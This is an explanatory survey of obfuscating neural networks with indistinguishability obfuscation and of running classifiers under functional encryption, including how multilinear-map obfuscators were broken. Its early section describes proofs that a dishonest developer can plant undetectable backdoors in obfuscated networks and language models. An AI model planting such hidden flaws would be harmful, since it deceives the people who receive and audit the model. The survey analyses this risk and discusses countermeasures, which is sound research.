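Circuits are awkward to use with machine-learning software, so *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that outputs a neural network. The owner trains a network as usual, rounds it, converts it into a Boolean circuit, applies iO to the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

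The last step is straightforward because ReLU neurons can compute logic gates. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals a OR b, and 1 − a equals NOT a. The recipient gets layers and weights that ordinary software can run, though the overhead of obfuscation makes this impractical for now. The visible weights describe the gates of the obfuscated circuit instead of the neurons the owner trained.

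Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a network adds no secrecy, because anyone can reverse the conversion. The guarantee is still that of iO, so two trained networks yield indistinguishable obfuscated networks if their circuits have the same size and behaviour. This includes networks that differed slightly before rounding but became equivalent afterwards.

### What the recipient loses

If obfuscation were ideal, an auditor inspecting a model's weights for faults and an adversary inspecting them for secrets could learn nothing that they couldn't learn by querying the model.

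Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for loan applications, then tests the model on past cases. They prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest consultancy could deliver a model with a hidden flaw that the bank has no efficient way to detect, even if it has the complete architecture and weights. With a further assumption, they extend the result to language models. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

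They compare the dishonest consultancy with an honest one that also obfuscates its models. If honest developers normally released plain weights, an obfuscated model would at least attract suspicion. The more developers obfuscated their models to protect intellectual property, the less a recipient could infer from the obfuscation.

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, study a more basic failure, in which a model gives correct answers on its training data but does no better than chance on new data. They prove that, given iO and a certain kind of digital signature, a recipient who has the model and its training data may have no efficient way to tell the model from one that is always right. This applies only when fresh data are hard to get, because otherwise the recipient can test the model on new cases. The flaw that Kalavasis and colleagues consider is harder to catch,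 because ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it.

Refusing obfuscated models would not fully solve the problem. Moitra and colleagues also prove, without assuming iO or any other unproven conjecture, that a developer with enough computing power can deceive a recipient whose computing power is below a fixed polynomial limit. Obfuscation makes the imbalance much worse, because extra computing power then helps the recipient only if it is enough to break the cryptography.

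On present evidence, the drawbacks of obfuscating a model with iO outweigh the benefits. iO does not assure the owner that the weights are hidden, and the proofs show that a recipient can become unable to detect serious flaws. An owner who wants customers to accept an obfuscated model would therefore need to give them another reason to trust it.

One option is certified training. An independent auditor could watch the training or examine the plain model, then run the obfuscator with the owner's random choices and check that its output matches the released file bit for bit. The recipient would still have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would have to be able to find flaws in the plain model.

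A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could reduce the need for trust. In principle, an owner could use one to prove that the released program came from an agreed training procedure and a fixed data set, while keeping the data and weights secret. The proof would not rule out flaws in the data, and producing it for a large model would require an enormous computation on top of the training.

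An owner could also prove a property of the model's behaviour, for instance that raising an applicant's income never lowers their loan score. A proof about the original rounded model also holds for the obfuscated one, because the two give the same output on every input. The bank would get a guarantee that covers every possible application, which testing can't provide. But the guarantee would cover only that property, and nobody knows how to write "contains no hidden flaws" as a mathematical statement about a language model.

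## Obfuscators built on multilinear maps and how they were broken

For twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody had a plausible way to achieve it efficiently for general programs. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (2013). They called it a candidate because its security rested on a new, untested assumption.

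The construction starts with a core obfuscator that handles only circuits of logarithmic depth, a class called NC1. To cover all circuits, the owner encrypts the original circuit twice with fully homomorphic encryption. The recipient runs both encrypted copies on an input and gets two encrypted answers. They give both answers to a small program, along with a proof that they computed them correctly. The program checks the proof and decrypts one answer. The owner applies the core obfuscator only to this small program, which contains the decryption key. For a model, encryption would protect the weights and the core obfuscator would protect the key.

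### From a circuit to a product of matrices

The core obfuscator first rewrites the circuit as a matrix branching program. Each step reads one input bit and uses it to choose between two matrices. The program multiplies the chosen matrices in order and outputs 0 if the product is the identity matrix and 1 otherwise.

An AND gate takes four steps. Let P be the matrix that swaps the first two of three items, and let Q swap the last two.

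| Step | Bit read | Matrix if the bit is 0 | Matrix if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | I | P |
| 2 | x2 | I | Q |
| 3 | x1 | I | P |
| 4 | x2 | I | Q |

If only x1 is 1, the program swaps the first two items twice, which restores the original order, so the output is 0. The same happens with Q if only x2 is 1. If both bits are 1, abc becomes bac, then bca, then cba, then cab. The product is not I, so the output is 1.

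Larger circuits use the result of one gate as an input to the next. Three items are too few for this. The AND gate produces a rotation, and two rotations of three items have the same effect in either order, so the four-step method would always give I. Barrington proved in 1986 that five items are enough for any circuit, and that a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d steps. At depth 10 that is about a million steps, so the core obfuscator needs shallow circuits.

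### Hiding the matrices

The obfuscator disguises the matrices M1, M2, M3 and so on by picking random invertible matrices R0, R1, R2, … and replacing each Mi with R(i−1)·Mi·Ri⁻¹. In the full product, adjacent Ri⁻¹ and Ri cancel. Kilian showed in 1988 that the disguised matrices for a single input reveal nothing beyond their product.

But someone with the obfuscated program has both matrices for every step, so they could multiply the matrices for only some of the steps and compare the results for different inputs. They could also treat x1 as 1 at step 1 and as 0 at step 3. With x2 = 0, the AND program would then give P, although every honest run with x2 = 0 gives I.

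Garg and colleagues block partial products by placing each matrix inside a larger one with random numbers on its diagonal. Only special vectors at the two ends of the full product remove these numbers. To block mixed inputs, they multiply every matrix by a random number and add a dummy program made of identity matrices, which has its own random numbers. The numbers have matching products only when the recipient uses each input bit consistently:

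| Choice for x1 | Main program, steps 1 and 3 | Dummy program, steps 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at both steps | 2 · 6 = 12 | 3 · 4 = 12 |
| 0 at both steps | 5 · 3 = 15 | 1 · 15 = 15 |
| 1, then 0 | 2 · 3 = 6 | 3 · 15 = 45 |

The recipient runs both programs and subtracts one result from the other. On an honest input, the difference is zero if the main program's product is I.

These measures don't stop a recipient from doing other algebra, such as inverting the matrices. The obfuscator therefore encodes every entry with a multilinear map, which is supposed to allow only additions, a limited number of multiplications and a test for zero.

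### Three ways to encode a number

Cryptographers name the three main maps after their inventors' initials and the year of publication. GGH13, by Garg, Gentry and Halevi, uses a small secret g, a random secret z and a large public modulus q. It encodes a value a as (a + g·r)/z modulo q, where r is small and random. Multiplying k encodings gives a denominator of z^k. The owner publishes h·z^k/g modulo q, where h is also fairly small. Multiplying the product by this number cancels z^k. If the product encodes zero, g cancels too and the result is small. Otherwise, g stays in the denominator and the result is usually large modulo q.

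The real scheme uses polynomials, but whole numbers can illustrate it. Let g = 7, h = 3, q = 10,007 and k = 2. The owner encodes 2 with the numerator 2 + 7·1 = 9, and 3 with the numerator 3 + 7·2 = 17. The recipient sees only 9/z and 17/z modulo q. To check that 2·3 = 6, they multiply these and subtract an encoding of 6, say 34/z². This gives 119/z², which the zero test turns into 3·119/7 = 51. That result is small, so 2·3 equals 6. If they subtract an encoding of 3 instead, say 31/z², the test computes 3·122/7 modulo 10,007, which is 4,341. This is large, so 2·3 doesn't equal 3.

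CLT13, by Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi, uses ordinary integers. Its public modulus x0 is the product of many secret primes. An encoding hides a separate numerator for each prime, and the Chinese remainder theorem combines them into one number modulo x0. The zero test returns a sum with one term for each prime.

GGH15, by Gentry, Gorbunov and Halevi, encodes a small matrix S as a matrix D for which A·D ≈ S·A′ modulo q. Multiplying two encodings gives A·D1·D2 ≈ S1·S2·A″. If S1·S2 is zero, only small errors remain. Wichs and Zirdelis used the same encoding relation to obfuscate compute-and-compare programs, and later lattice schemes reuse it.

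### What a successful zero test gives away

In all three maps, a successful zero test returns a number too small to have wrapped around the modulus q. The recipient therefore gets an exact equation in the hidden values, which is much easier to work with than an equation modulo q.

Suppose the recipient in the GGH13 example also has an encoding of zero with the numerator 14. Multiplying it by the encodings of 2 and 3 gives two more encodings of zero, and the tests return 3·14·9/7 = 54 and 3·14·17/7 = 102. Their greatest common divisor is 6, and dividing by it gives the hidden numerators, 9 and 17.

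Garg, Gentry and Halevi described an attack of this kind when they published GGH13. It recovers less with polynomials than it does here, but in *Zeroizing Without Low-Level Zeroes* (2015), Coron, Gentry and colleagues report that Hu and Jia used it to break the key-exchange protocol built on GGH13. Hu and Jia's attack, presented at a conference in 2016, did not break the candidate obfuscator because it needs encodings of zero that the recipient can still multiply by other encodings, and the obfuscator doesn't publish any.

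### Breaking CLT13 and its repairs

Attacks that use common divisors fail against CLT13 because its zero test returns a sum. Cheon, Han and colleagues (2014) got around this in *Cryptanalysis on the Multilinear Map over the Integers and its Related Problems* by arranging the results of many zero tests in matrices.

Take two secret primes and two encodings, B0 and B1, with hidden numerators (2, 5) and (3, 4). The attacker multiplies each by two encodings of zero and two helper encodings, in every combination, and tests the products. Leaving out constants that later cancel, the results might be:

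- for B0, a matrix W0 with rows (7, 5) and (12, 10);
- for B1, a matrix W1 with rows (7, 4) and (11, 8).

W0 and W1 are each a product of three matrices, and only the middle one differs between them. Computing W0·W1⁻¹ cancels the right-hand matrix and leaves the ratio of the middle matrices, multiplied by the left-hand matrix on one side and its inverse on the other. Multiplying by a matrix and its inverse in this way doesn't change the eigenvalues, so W0·W1⁻¹ has eigenvalues 2/3 and 5/4, the ratios of the hidden numerators.

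From the fraction 2/3, the attacker knows to compute 2·B1 − 3·B0, which is zero modulo the first prime but not the second. With primes 101 and 103 and ignoring z, B0 is 5,052 and B1 is 5,154, so the result is −4,848. Its greatest common divisor with x0 = 10,403 is 101. The attacker has now factored x0 and can use the factors to recover every other secret in the scheme.

In *Immunizing Multilinear Maps Against Zeroizing Attacks*, Boneh, Wu and Zimmerman tried to repair the map, but Coron and colleagues broke the repair. They also showed that the attack works without initial encodings of zero, as long as the final products are zero. Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi then designed a replacement, CLT15. Cheon, Lee and Ryu attacked it within the year in *Cryptanalysis of the New CLT Multilinear Maps* (2015).

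Coron and colleagues also attacked the 2013 obfuscator when it used CLT13, though only for certain branching programs. The attacker must be able to cut the program into sections and change the input bits of one section without affecting the others. Each section then serves as one of the three matrices. The AND program above resists this division because it alternates between x1 and x2. A program that finished with x1 before reading x2 would be easier to divide.

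### Annihilation attacks

In 2016, Miles, Sahai and Zhandry broke several GGH13-based obfuscators with an annihilation attack. They looked for polynomials that, applied to the numbers from successful zero tests, cancel the leading terms for one program but not for another with the same behaviour. An attacker can use such a polynomial to work out which of the two programs the owner obfuscated.

*Cryptanalyses of Candidate Branching Program Obfuscators* (Chen, Gentry and Halevi, 2017) illustrates a version of the attack with two programs that always output 0. In simplified form, both read x1, then x2, then x1 again. One contains only identity matrices. When x1 = 1, the other uses a matrix P at the first step and P⁻¹ at the third, and these cancel.

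The attacker adds the test results for the inputs 11 and 00 and subtracts those for 10 and 01. Let F1 and F0 be the random errors in the encodings of the middle step for x2 = 1 and x2 = 0. In the program made of identity matrices, they contribute F1 − F0 − F1 + F0 = 0. In the other program, they contribute P·(F1 − F0)·P⁻¹ − (F1 − F0). For example, if P swaps two items and F1 − F0 has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), this has rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3). This difference lets the attacker tell the two programs apart even though they give the same outputs.

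An attack of this kind is serious for a model owner even though it doesn't recover the original program. It breaks indistinguishability, which was the obfuscator's only security guarantee. Goldwasser and Rothblum's best-possible guarantee also depends on indistinguishability.

The random diagonal numbers in the 2013 obfuscator protected it from the original annihilation attack. Chen and colleagues overcame them for programs that an attacker can divide into three sections:

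1. They compare determinants of matrices built from test results to find the multiples of g.
2. They recover ratios of the random numbers that prevent mixed inputs. These ratios appear as repeated eigenvalues.
3. They use the ratios to line up the results of different runs, then calculate the rank of a matrix built from them. The rank differs between the two programs, despite the random diagonals.

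All three steps run in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. After the first step, a quantum computer could instead recover g itself and break GGH13 completely. Chen and colleagues also attacked the version of the obfuscator that uses GGH15, but this attack needs either a quantum computer or subexponential time on a classical one, which is still more than polynomial. Gu claims a similar attack on a variant of GGH13 designed to work without g in *Cryptanalysis of indistinguishability obfuscation using GGH13 without ideals* (2017).

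### Proofs in idealised models

The security proofs for these obfuscators assumed an ideal multilinear map, where an adversary can add, multiply and test encodings, but learns from each test only whether the encoded value is zero. A real test returns a number, and all the attacks use this extra information.

Brakerski and Rothblum (2013), in *Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation for All Circuits via Generic Graded Encoding*, proved that their obfuscator achieves VBB security for every circuit in the ideal model, given some further assumptions. Barak and colleagues had already proved this impossible for real programs, so no real map could preserve the whole guarantee. This was an early sign that the ideal model assumed too much. The proof could still show that an attack had to exploit the map's internal structure, as the actual attacks did.

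Miles, Sahai and Zhandry responded to the annihilation attack with modified obfuscators, as did Garg, Mukherjee and Srinivasan in separate work. Their combined paper proves security in a "weak multilinear map" model, which also gives the adversary information from successful zero tests. This model is better because it covers the attacks known when they designed it.

However, Chen and colleagues found that even this model doesn't seem to cover their eigenvalue step. The modifications alone don't stop their attack on programs that can be divided into sections. The obfuscators covered by the proof resist the attack because they use dual-input programs, in which each step reads two input bits, arranged so that nobody can divide the program. Even so, the model doesn't describe everything an adversary can do with a real map.

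### What has survived

Cheon, Hhan and colleagues, in *Cryptanalyses of branching program obfuscations over GGH13 multilinear map* (2018), attacked every existing branching-program obfuscator based on GGH13, at all the recommended parameters. Dividing one GGH13 encoding by another removes the secret z and leaves a ratio of two small polynomials modulo q. The attack starts by recovering the polynomials from this ratio, which is known as the NTRU problem. Larger parameters might make this step infeasible again, but they would also enlarge programs that are already impractical.

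None of the attacks described here breaks a dual-input obfuscator that uses CLT13 or GGH15. The CLT13 version could at best be secure against ordinary computers, because a large quantum computer could factor x0. Obfuscators for evasive functions are also less exposed, since Coron and colleagues point out that all these attacks need successful zero tests. If only a password produces a zero, someone without the password gets no equations, whereas the recipient of an obfuscated yes-or-no classifier could get as many as they wanted.

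The obfuscators that remain unbroken deserve little confidence. Hhan and Pellet-Mary (2018) observed in *Cryptanalysis of branching program obfuscators* that all three maps have known weaknesses, and that every attack on iO up to then had exploited the map. The dual-input obfuscators still reveal equations in their secrets and are safe only while nobody can solve them. Coron and colleagues say that judging this would require progress on the long-standing question of which systems of nonlinear equations can be solved efficiently. An owner who released a model this way would be relying on the equations staying unsolved for as long as the weights were worth stealing, because recipients could keep the file until somebody found a better attack.

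## Functional encryption for classifiers on encrypted inputs

Garg and colleagues used their 2013 obfuscator to build functional encryption (FE), in which each key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Cryptographers have since found efficient FE schemes that handle linear and quadratic functions without multilinear maps, and researchers have used these schemes to run small classifiers on encrypted inputs. The schemes protect the input but leave the classifier's weights exposed.

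### Who is protected from whom

Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen*, give the example of a drug company that wants to run a neural network on patients' health data. A health authority that the patients trust oversees the study. The FE scheme consists of four algorithms:

- Setup: the authority generates a public key and a master secret key.
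- Key generation: the authority uses the master secret key to make a key for a function f, here the company's network, and gives it to the company.
- Encryption: a patient encrypts their data x with the public key.
- Decryption: the company applies the key for f to the ciphertext and gets f(x).

The company never sees x, and it can't compute a different function without another key from the authority. The authority does no work for individual patients, whereas with homomorphic encryption somebody would have to decrypt every result.

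Cryptographers usually define the security of FE by a game. The adversary picks two inputs, x0 and x1, and receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random. It may request keys for any functions f for which f(x0) = f(x1). The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary's probability of guessing which input was encrypted is at most negligibly above 1/2. Without the condition on f, the adversary could win by decrypting with a key and comparing the result with f(x0) and f(x1).

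This definition allows some insecure schemes. Suppose f is a one-way permutation, so that no two inputs share an output. An adversary with a key for f then cannot choose two different inputs, so even a scheme whose key reveals x outright satisfies the definition. A stricter definition requires a simulator that, given only the outputs, can imitate everything the adversary sees, but Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues note in *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* that this is not always achievable.

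### The weights are in the key

Neither definition protects f. Jain, Lin and Luo point out in *On the Optimal Succinctness and Efficiency of Functional Encryption and Attribute-Based Encryption* that FE doesn't aim to hide the function, so a key may include its full description in the clear. This lets them keep the rest of the key the same size however large the function is. For a classifier, the description of f includes the weights. Revealing them does no harm in the drug company example, because the company owns the network and has to show it to the authority anyway. But an owner who gave a recipient such a key would also be giving them the model.

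Public-key functional encryption cannot hide a linear model, because the recipient can encrypt inputs of their choice and work out the weights from the scores.

Function-hiding FE also protects the function. In its security game, the adversary also submits pairs of functions, f0 and f1, and must tell whether it received keys and ciphertexts for the first or the second member of every pair. The condition becomes f0(x0) = f1(x1) for every combination of function pair and input pair. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind by Kim and colleagues that computes weighted sums and hides both the weights and the data from the party that decrypts.

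The scheme is of little use to an owner who wants to give a model away. Encryption requires the master secret key, so the owner, or somebody the owner trusts, has to encrypt every input. A recipient who had that key could work out the weights. A recipient who learned what the encrypted inputs were could also recover the weights, because n linearly independent inputs give enough equations to solve for n weights.

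### Computing a linear score

In 2015, Abdalla and colleagues gave a simple public-key scheme for weighted sums, or inner products. It uses a group of prime order p with generator g. The authority picks a random secret number si for each input coordinate and publishes hi = g^si. To encrypt x = (x1, …, xn), a user picks a random r and computes

c0 = g^r and ci = hi^r · g^xi for each i.

The key for the weights y = (y1, …, yn) is k = s1·y1 + … + sn·yn modulo p, together with y itself. The server computes

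(c1^y1 · … · cn^yn) / c0^k = g^(x1·y1 + … + xn·yn).

The numerator contains the factor g^(r·k), and the denominator equals that factor, so the randomness cancels. The server then finds the remaining exponent of g, which is the score.

A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, a group of 11 elements. The weights are (3, 2), the input is (1, 2), the authority's secrets are (4, 7), and the user picks r = 3.

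| Step | Calculation modulo 23 (modulo 11 for the key) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 2^4, 2^7 | 16, 13 |
| Ciphertext | 2^3, 16^3 · 2^1, 13^3 · 2^2 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Key for (3, 2) | 4·3 + 7·2 | 4 |
| Decryption | (4^3 · 2^2) / 8^4 | 13 |

Since 13 is 2^7, the score is 7, which equals 3·1 + 2·2.

The input (3, −1) also scores 7, and the security proof shows that the server can't tell it from (1, 2). The proof relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, that g^(ab) looks random even given g^a and g^b. It builds the ciphertext from g^a, g^b and a third element that is either g^(ab) or random. If the third element is g^(ab), the ciphertext encrypts one of the two inputs. If it is random, the ciphertext encrypts a random point on the line through both inputs. Every point on that line has the same score under every key the adversary may request, so the ciphertext contains no information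 about which input was chosen. An adversary that could tell the two inputs apart could therefore be used to distinguish g^(ab) from a random element, which would break the assumption.

This proof requires the adversary to choose its two inputs before seeing the public key. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé removed that restriction in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*.

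The scheme can only compute scores that lie in a known, small range, because the last step of decryption requires the server to find the score from g^score, which is a discrete logarithm. In a secure group this must be infeasible in general, or anyone could compute the authority's secrets from the public key. Standard methods take a number of steps proportional to the square root of the size of the range, so a trillion possible scores take about a million steps, but a range of 2^256 would take about 2^128.

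A linear classifier stays well within this limit. With 784 pixels from 0 to 255 and weights from 0 to 15, the score is at most about 3 million. But scores grow quickly when a network multiplies values together. Abdalla and colleagues also built a version from LWE that avoids the discrete logarithm, but it still computes only weighted sums.

### Squaring the hidden neurons

Quadratic FE can evaluate a network with one hidden layer, provided that each hidden neuron squares its weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. Suppose the hidden neurons compute (x1 + 2·x2)² and (x1 − x2)², and the output is three times the first minus the second. Multiplying this out gives

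2·x1² + 14·x1·x2 + 11·x2².

The whole network is a single quadratic polynomial, so it needs only one key. On the input (1, 2), both forms give 74.

*Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans et al., 2019) presents an FE scheme for quadratic polynomials. It uses a pairing, a map e that takes elements of two groups to a third and satisfies e(g1^a, g2^b) = e(g1, g2)^(ab). The pairing multiplies two hidden numbers, but the result is in the third group and can't be paired again, so the scheme is limited to degree two. The server then takes a discrete logarithm to get the result, as in the linear scheme. The key consists of one group element and the polynomial in the clear.

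Evaluating a general quadratic polynomial in 784 pixels would require about 1.2 million pairings. Ryffel and colleagues used a network with only 40 hidden neurons, and the server can compute the neurons' encrypted weighted sums directly from the encrypted pixels. This leaves 80 pairings, which the server can reuse for all ten digits. The researchers also reduced the weights and pixels to 4 bits each to keep the scores small, with little effect on accuracy. Because every discrete logarithm has the same base, the server can prepare a table of them in advance.

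### Encrypted digits and what came after

Dufour-Sans, Gay and Pointcheval tried this kind of classifier in *Reading in the Dark* (2018). It used ten keys, one for each digit's score, and chose the digit with the highest score. Carpov and colleagues report that it correctly identified 97.54 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images.

The 2019 paper builds on that work by adding unencrypted layers after the encrypted part. It uses 60,000 artificial images of digits in two fonts and reports accuracy of over 97.7 per cent. On a laptop-class processor, encrypting an image took 12.1 seconds, evaluating the function 2.97 seconds and finding the discrete logarithms 24 milliseconds. These times are tolerable for a single small image, but most of the delay comes from encryption, which the person whose data is being protected has to perform.

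Later networks are deeper mainly in their unencrypted part, because FE decrypts as it computes. Once the server has applied a key, it has an unencrypted result and can't apply another key to it. *Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption*, by Hong, Kim and colleagues, lists earlier implementations. The deepest is a five-layer network by Xu and colleagues that is only partly encrypted.

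Hong and colleagues got around this by issuing keys for a combined function, which applies a layer and then encrypts the result again. Their encryption method is linear in the message, so the combined function is still quadratic when the layer is quadratic. Random linear transformations disguise the values between layers, and the last key removes these transformations. In principle, the scheme can evaluate any composition of quadratic layers.

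The benchmark for two quadratic layers with six inputs took about four hours to evaluate, after another four hours of key generation, though the client needed only about a second. The protocol also requires separate keys for each client. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so full encryption is still far from practical even for handwritten digits.

More recent research still uses simple functions. *Leveraging Functional Encryption and Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Forecasting* (2025) uses inner products. In *A New Construction Method for More Efficient Quadratic … Functional Encryption Schemes*, Zalonis, Scheu-Hachtel and Armknecht (2026) make quadratic schemes more efficient for data held by several clients by accepting slightly noisy answers.

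### Reconstructing the input

A server that runs a partly encrypted network sees the intermediate values as well as the final label. Carpov and colleagues tested how much these values reveal about the input. The server knows f, so it can take similar data of its own, compute the intermediate values, and train a neural network to reconstruct the input from them. The researchers didn't have to break or even run the encryption, because functional encryption outputs the same numbers as the plain function.

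Given only the predicted label, the attacking network could do no better than draw an average example of the digit. Given one intermediate value, it did hardly any better. With ten values, its reconstructions showed the strokes and style of the original handwriting.

In a second experiment, the classifier predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With six to ten intermediate values, an attacker could tell with very high confidence whether a person was male. The results for some ethnic groups are less reliable because the data contained few people from those groups. All the results are lower bounds on the leakage, since a better attacking network might recover more.

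Ryffel and colleagues found a similar leak in their own system. An attacker could identify the font with 93.5 per cent accuracy from the ten scores meant to identify the digit. The first of two remedies they tried was to release fewer values and leave more of the computation to the unencrypted layers. With four values, the attacker's accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent. With three, the classifier still recognised 97.1 per cent of digits.

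The second remedy was to train the classifier against a simulated attacker, rewarding it for recognising digits and penalising it when the attacker recognised fonts. Ten other kinds of attacking model then scored between 52.5 and 58.9 per cent at telling the two fonts apart, where guessing would score 50. But this training protects only a feature the developer thought of in advance. Carpov and colleagues argue that their reconstruction attack would still work, because the system releases so many values. Their own remedy is also to use fewer keys. By adding a small unencrypted network, they matched the ten-key classifier's accuracy with five.

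### Why each key adds to the leak

For linear functions, the number of keys matters because each independent key gives the server another equation for the input. In the example above, a server with the key for (3, 2) learns that 3·x1 + 2·x2 = 7, which leaves a line of possible inputs. If it also has a key for (1, 1), it learns that x1 + x2 = 3, and the only input that fits both equations is (1, 2). Abdalla and colleagues point out that n independent keys always reveal all n coordinates, and that no design can prevent this because it follows from the outputs the keys are meant to reveal.

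The security definition allows for this. Each new key for a function f adds the condition f(x0) = f(x1), so the guarantee covers fewer pairs of inputs, and it covers no two distinct inputs once the keys together determine the input.

Ten linear equations would leave most of an arbitrary 784-pixel image undetermined. But handwritten digits resemble one another, so an attacker who has seen many of them needs far fewer than 784 numbers to make a good guess at the image. Before issuing another key, an authority therefore has to consider which keys the server already has and what its operator already knows about the data.

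### One key for the whole classifier

FE for arbitrary functions would hide the intermediate values from the server. The authority could issue a single key for the entire network, including the final choice of label, and the server would learn only that label. Ryffel and colleagues describe building such a scheme as "essentially equivalent" to building iO.

To build functional encryption from indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), the key for a function f can be an obfuscated program that contains the master secret key, decrypts an encrypted input x and returns f(x). The construction needs extra cryptography because iO alone does not guarantee that the master secret key stays hidden.

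The owner can also encrypt the model instead of the data. The ciphertext then contains the weights, and each key is for a function f that represents one question, with f(weights) as the model's answer. This hides the weights, but the recipient needs a new key from the owner for every question. FE for all circuits can remove this dependence on the owner because a function's output can itself be a new ciphertext, a property cryptographers have used to turn FE into iO.

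The equivalence no longer means that general FE depends on multilinear maps. According to Jain, Lin and Luo, FE for circuits can now rest on three well-studied assumptions. But Hong and colleagues still consider general FE too inefficient to be feasible except in theory, so they built their slow protocol from quadratic functions instead.

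## Indistinguishability obfuscation from established assumptions

In functional encryption (FE), decrypting with a key can produce a new ciphertext instead of a plain answer. In 2015, cryptographers used this to show that an efficient enough FE scheme would give indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Jain, Lin and Sahai built such a scheme without multilinear maps in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021). Its security relies on the hardness of four problems that others had long studied for unrelated reasons. The construction is the best evidence so far that iO exists, but a large quantum computer would break it.

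### Extending an encrypted input

Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption*, let the recipient build up an encrypted input one bit at a time. In simplified form, the obfuscated program consists of one key for each step and a ciphertext containing the circuit C. Each key except the last turns a ciphertext into two, one for each value of the next input bit, and the last key gives the output. The ideal obfuscator described earlier works the same way, except that it needs an oracle to unmask each result.

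Every key except the last computes a function that runs the FE scheme's own encryption algorithm, so encryption has to use few gates. If encrypting for a step took as many gates as the function that the step's key computes, each function would be at least twice as large as the next one, because it produces two ciphertexts for the next step. With 784 binary pixels, the first function would be about 2^784 times as large as the last.

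Ananth and Jain (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Compact Functional Encryption*, call an FE scheme compact if encryption time depends only on the security parameter and message length, not on the function's size or output length. They proved that a compact scheme gives iO even if it supports only one key, handles only functions in NC1 (circuits of logarithmic depth), and doesn't hide the function in the key. In 2015, every known compact scheme for general functions relied on iO, so using the theorem to build an obfuscator still required a compact scheme that didn't.

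Ananth and Jain took a different route from compact FE to iO, using multi-input FE, in which one key computes a function of several ciphertexts. One ciphertext hides the program, and each input position has two more, one for 0 and one for 1. The recipient picks one of the two at each position. To combine two positions, Ananth and Jain made the first ciphertext a key that turns the second into an encryption of both messages. Repeating this gives a scheme for any number of positions.

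### Why ordinary hardness is not enough

The security proof must show that nobody can tell an obfuscation of C1 from an obfuscation of an equivalent circuit C2. It switches from C1 to C2 one input at a time, which takes about 2^n steps for n input bits. If an adversary can notice each step with probability at most ε, the proof only limits their chance of noticing the whole change to about 2^n·ε. Even when ε is negligible, this bound can be greater than 1, which makes it useless.

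The proof therefore assumes sub-exponential hardness, meaning that ε is at most 2^(−λ^c) for some constant c above zero, where λ is the security parameter. If c were 1/2 and the input had 784 bits, the owner could set λ to 1,568², or about 2.5 million. Then ε would be at most 2^−1568 for each step, and the total would be at most about 2^−784. This λ is large, but it grows only polynomially with the input length.

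Ananth and Jain say this requirement "seems" inherent in iO, but they know of no proof. The intuition is that iO guarantees nothing if C1 and C2 differ on even one input. A security proof must therefore use the fact that they agree everywhere, and nobody knows an efficient way to check this for arbitrary circuits.

### Four assumptions

Jain and colleagues assume that no efficient adversary can do any of the following, even with a sub-exponentially small advantage:

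| Assumption | What the adversary cannot do | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell the results of linear equations modulo a number from random numbers, when every result has a small error | Computation on encrypted data |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields | Do the same modulo a large prime, when most results are exact and a few are completely random | A disguise for the generator's seed |
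| Pseudorandom generator in NC0 | Tell the generator's output from random bits, although each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits | Random-looking numbers that mask errors |
| Decision linear (DLIN) | Given g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(ys) in a group with a pairing, tell g^(r+s) from a random element | FE for quadratic polynomials |

In outline, LWE allows most of the computation to run on encrypted data. The final decryption leaves small errors that depend on secret values. A recipient who saw these errors could exploit them, much as earlier attacks exploited the results of zero tests in multilinear maps. The FE key therefore adds a random-looking number to each result before releasing it.

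The FE key works through a pairing, which limits it to quadratic polynomials in the hidden numbers. The only known way to multiply more hidden numbers together was to use the multilinear maps that attackers kept breaking. Jain and colleagues avoided these maps by generating the masks with a formula that multiplies at most two hidden values together. Public values can appear in the formula any fixed number of times, because multiplying by a known number doesn't need the pairing.

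### A generator that needs only one hidden multiplication

An output bit of the generator might depend on five seed bits, and computing it generally requires a polynomial of degree five. Storing products of seed bits in advance would lower the degree, but a seed of n bits has about n²/2 pairs, which can exceed the number of output bits. The stored values must be shorter than the output, or the FE scheme won't be compact.

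LPN provides a shorter secret to work with. The owner publishes a matrix A and

b = s·A + e + σ,

where σ is the seed, s is a short secret vector and e is zero in most positions. If LPN is hard, b looks random and hides the seed. But b − s·A equals σ + e, which is the correct seed in most positions. The FE key can apply the generator to this slightly damaged seed.

For a small example, work modulo 101 and suppose that one output is the product of three seed bits. Let the secret be s = 7, the public numbers A = (3, 5, 8), the seed σ = (1, 1, 1) and the error e = (0, 40, 0). The owner publishes b = (22, 76, 57), and the FE key computes

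(22 − 3s)·(76 − 5s)·(57 − 8s).

This is cubic in s, but the owner can store s and s² as hidden values. Computing the s³ term then takes one hidden multiplication, s times s². In the full scheme, the owner stores all products up to half the required degree. This list stays short because s can be much shorter than the seed.

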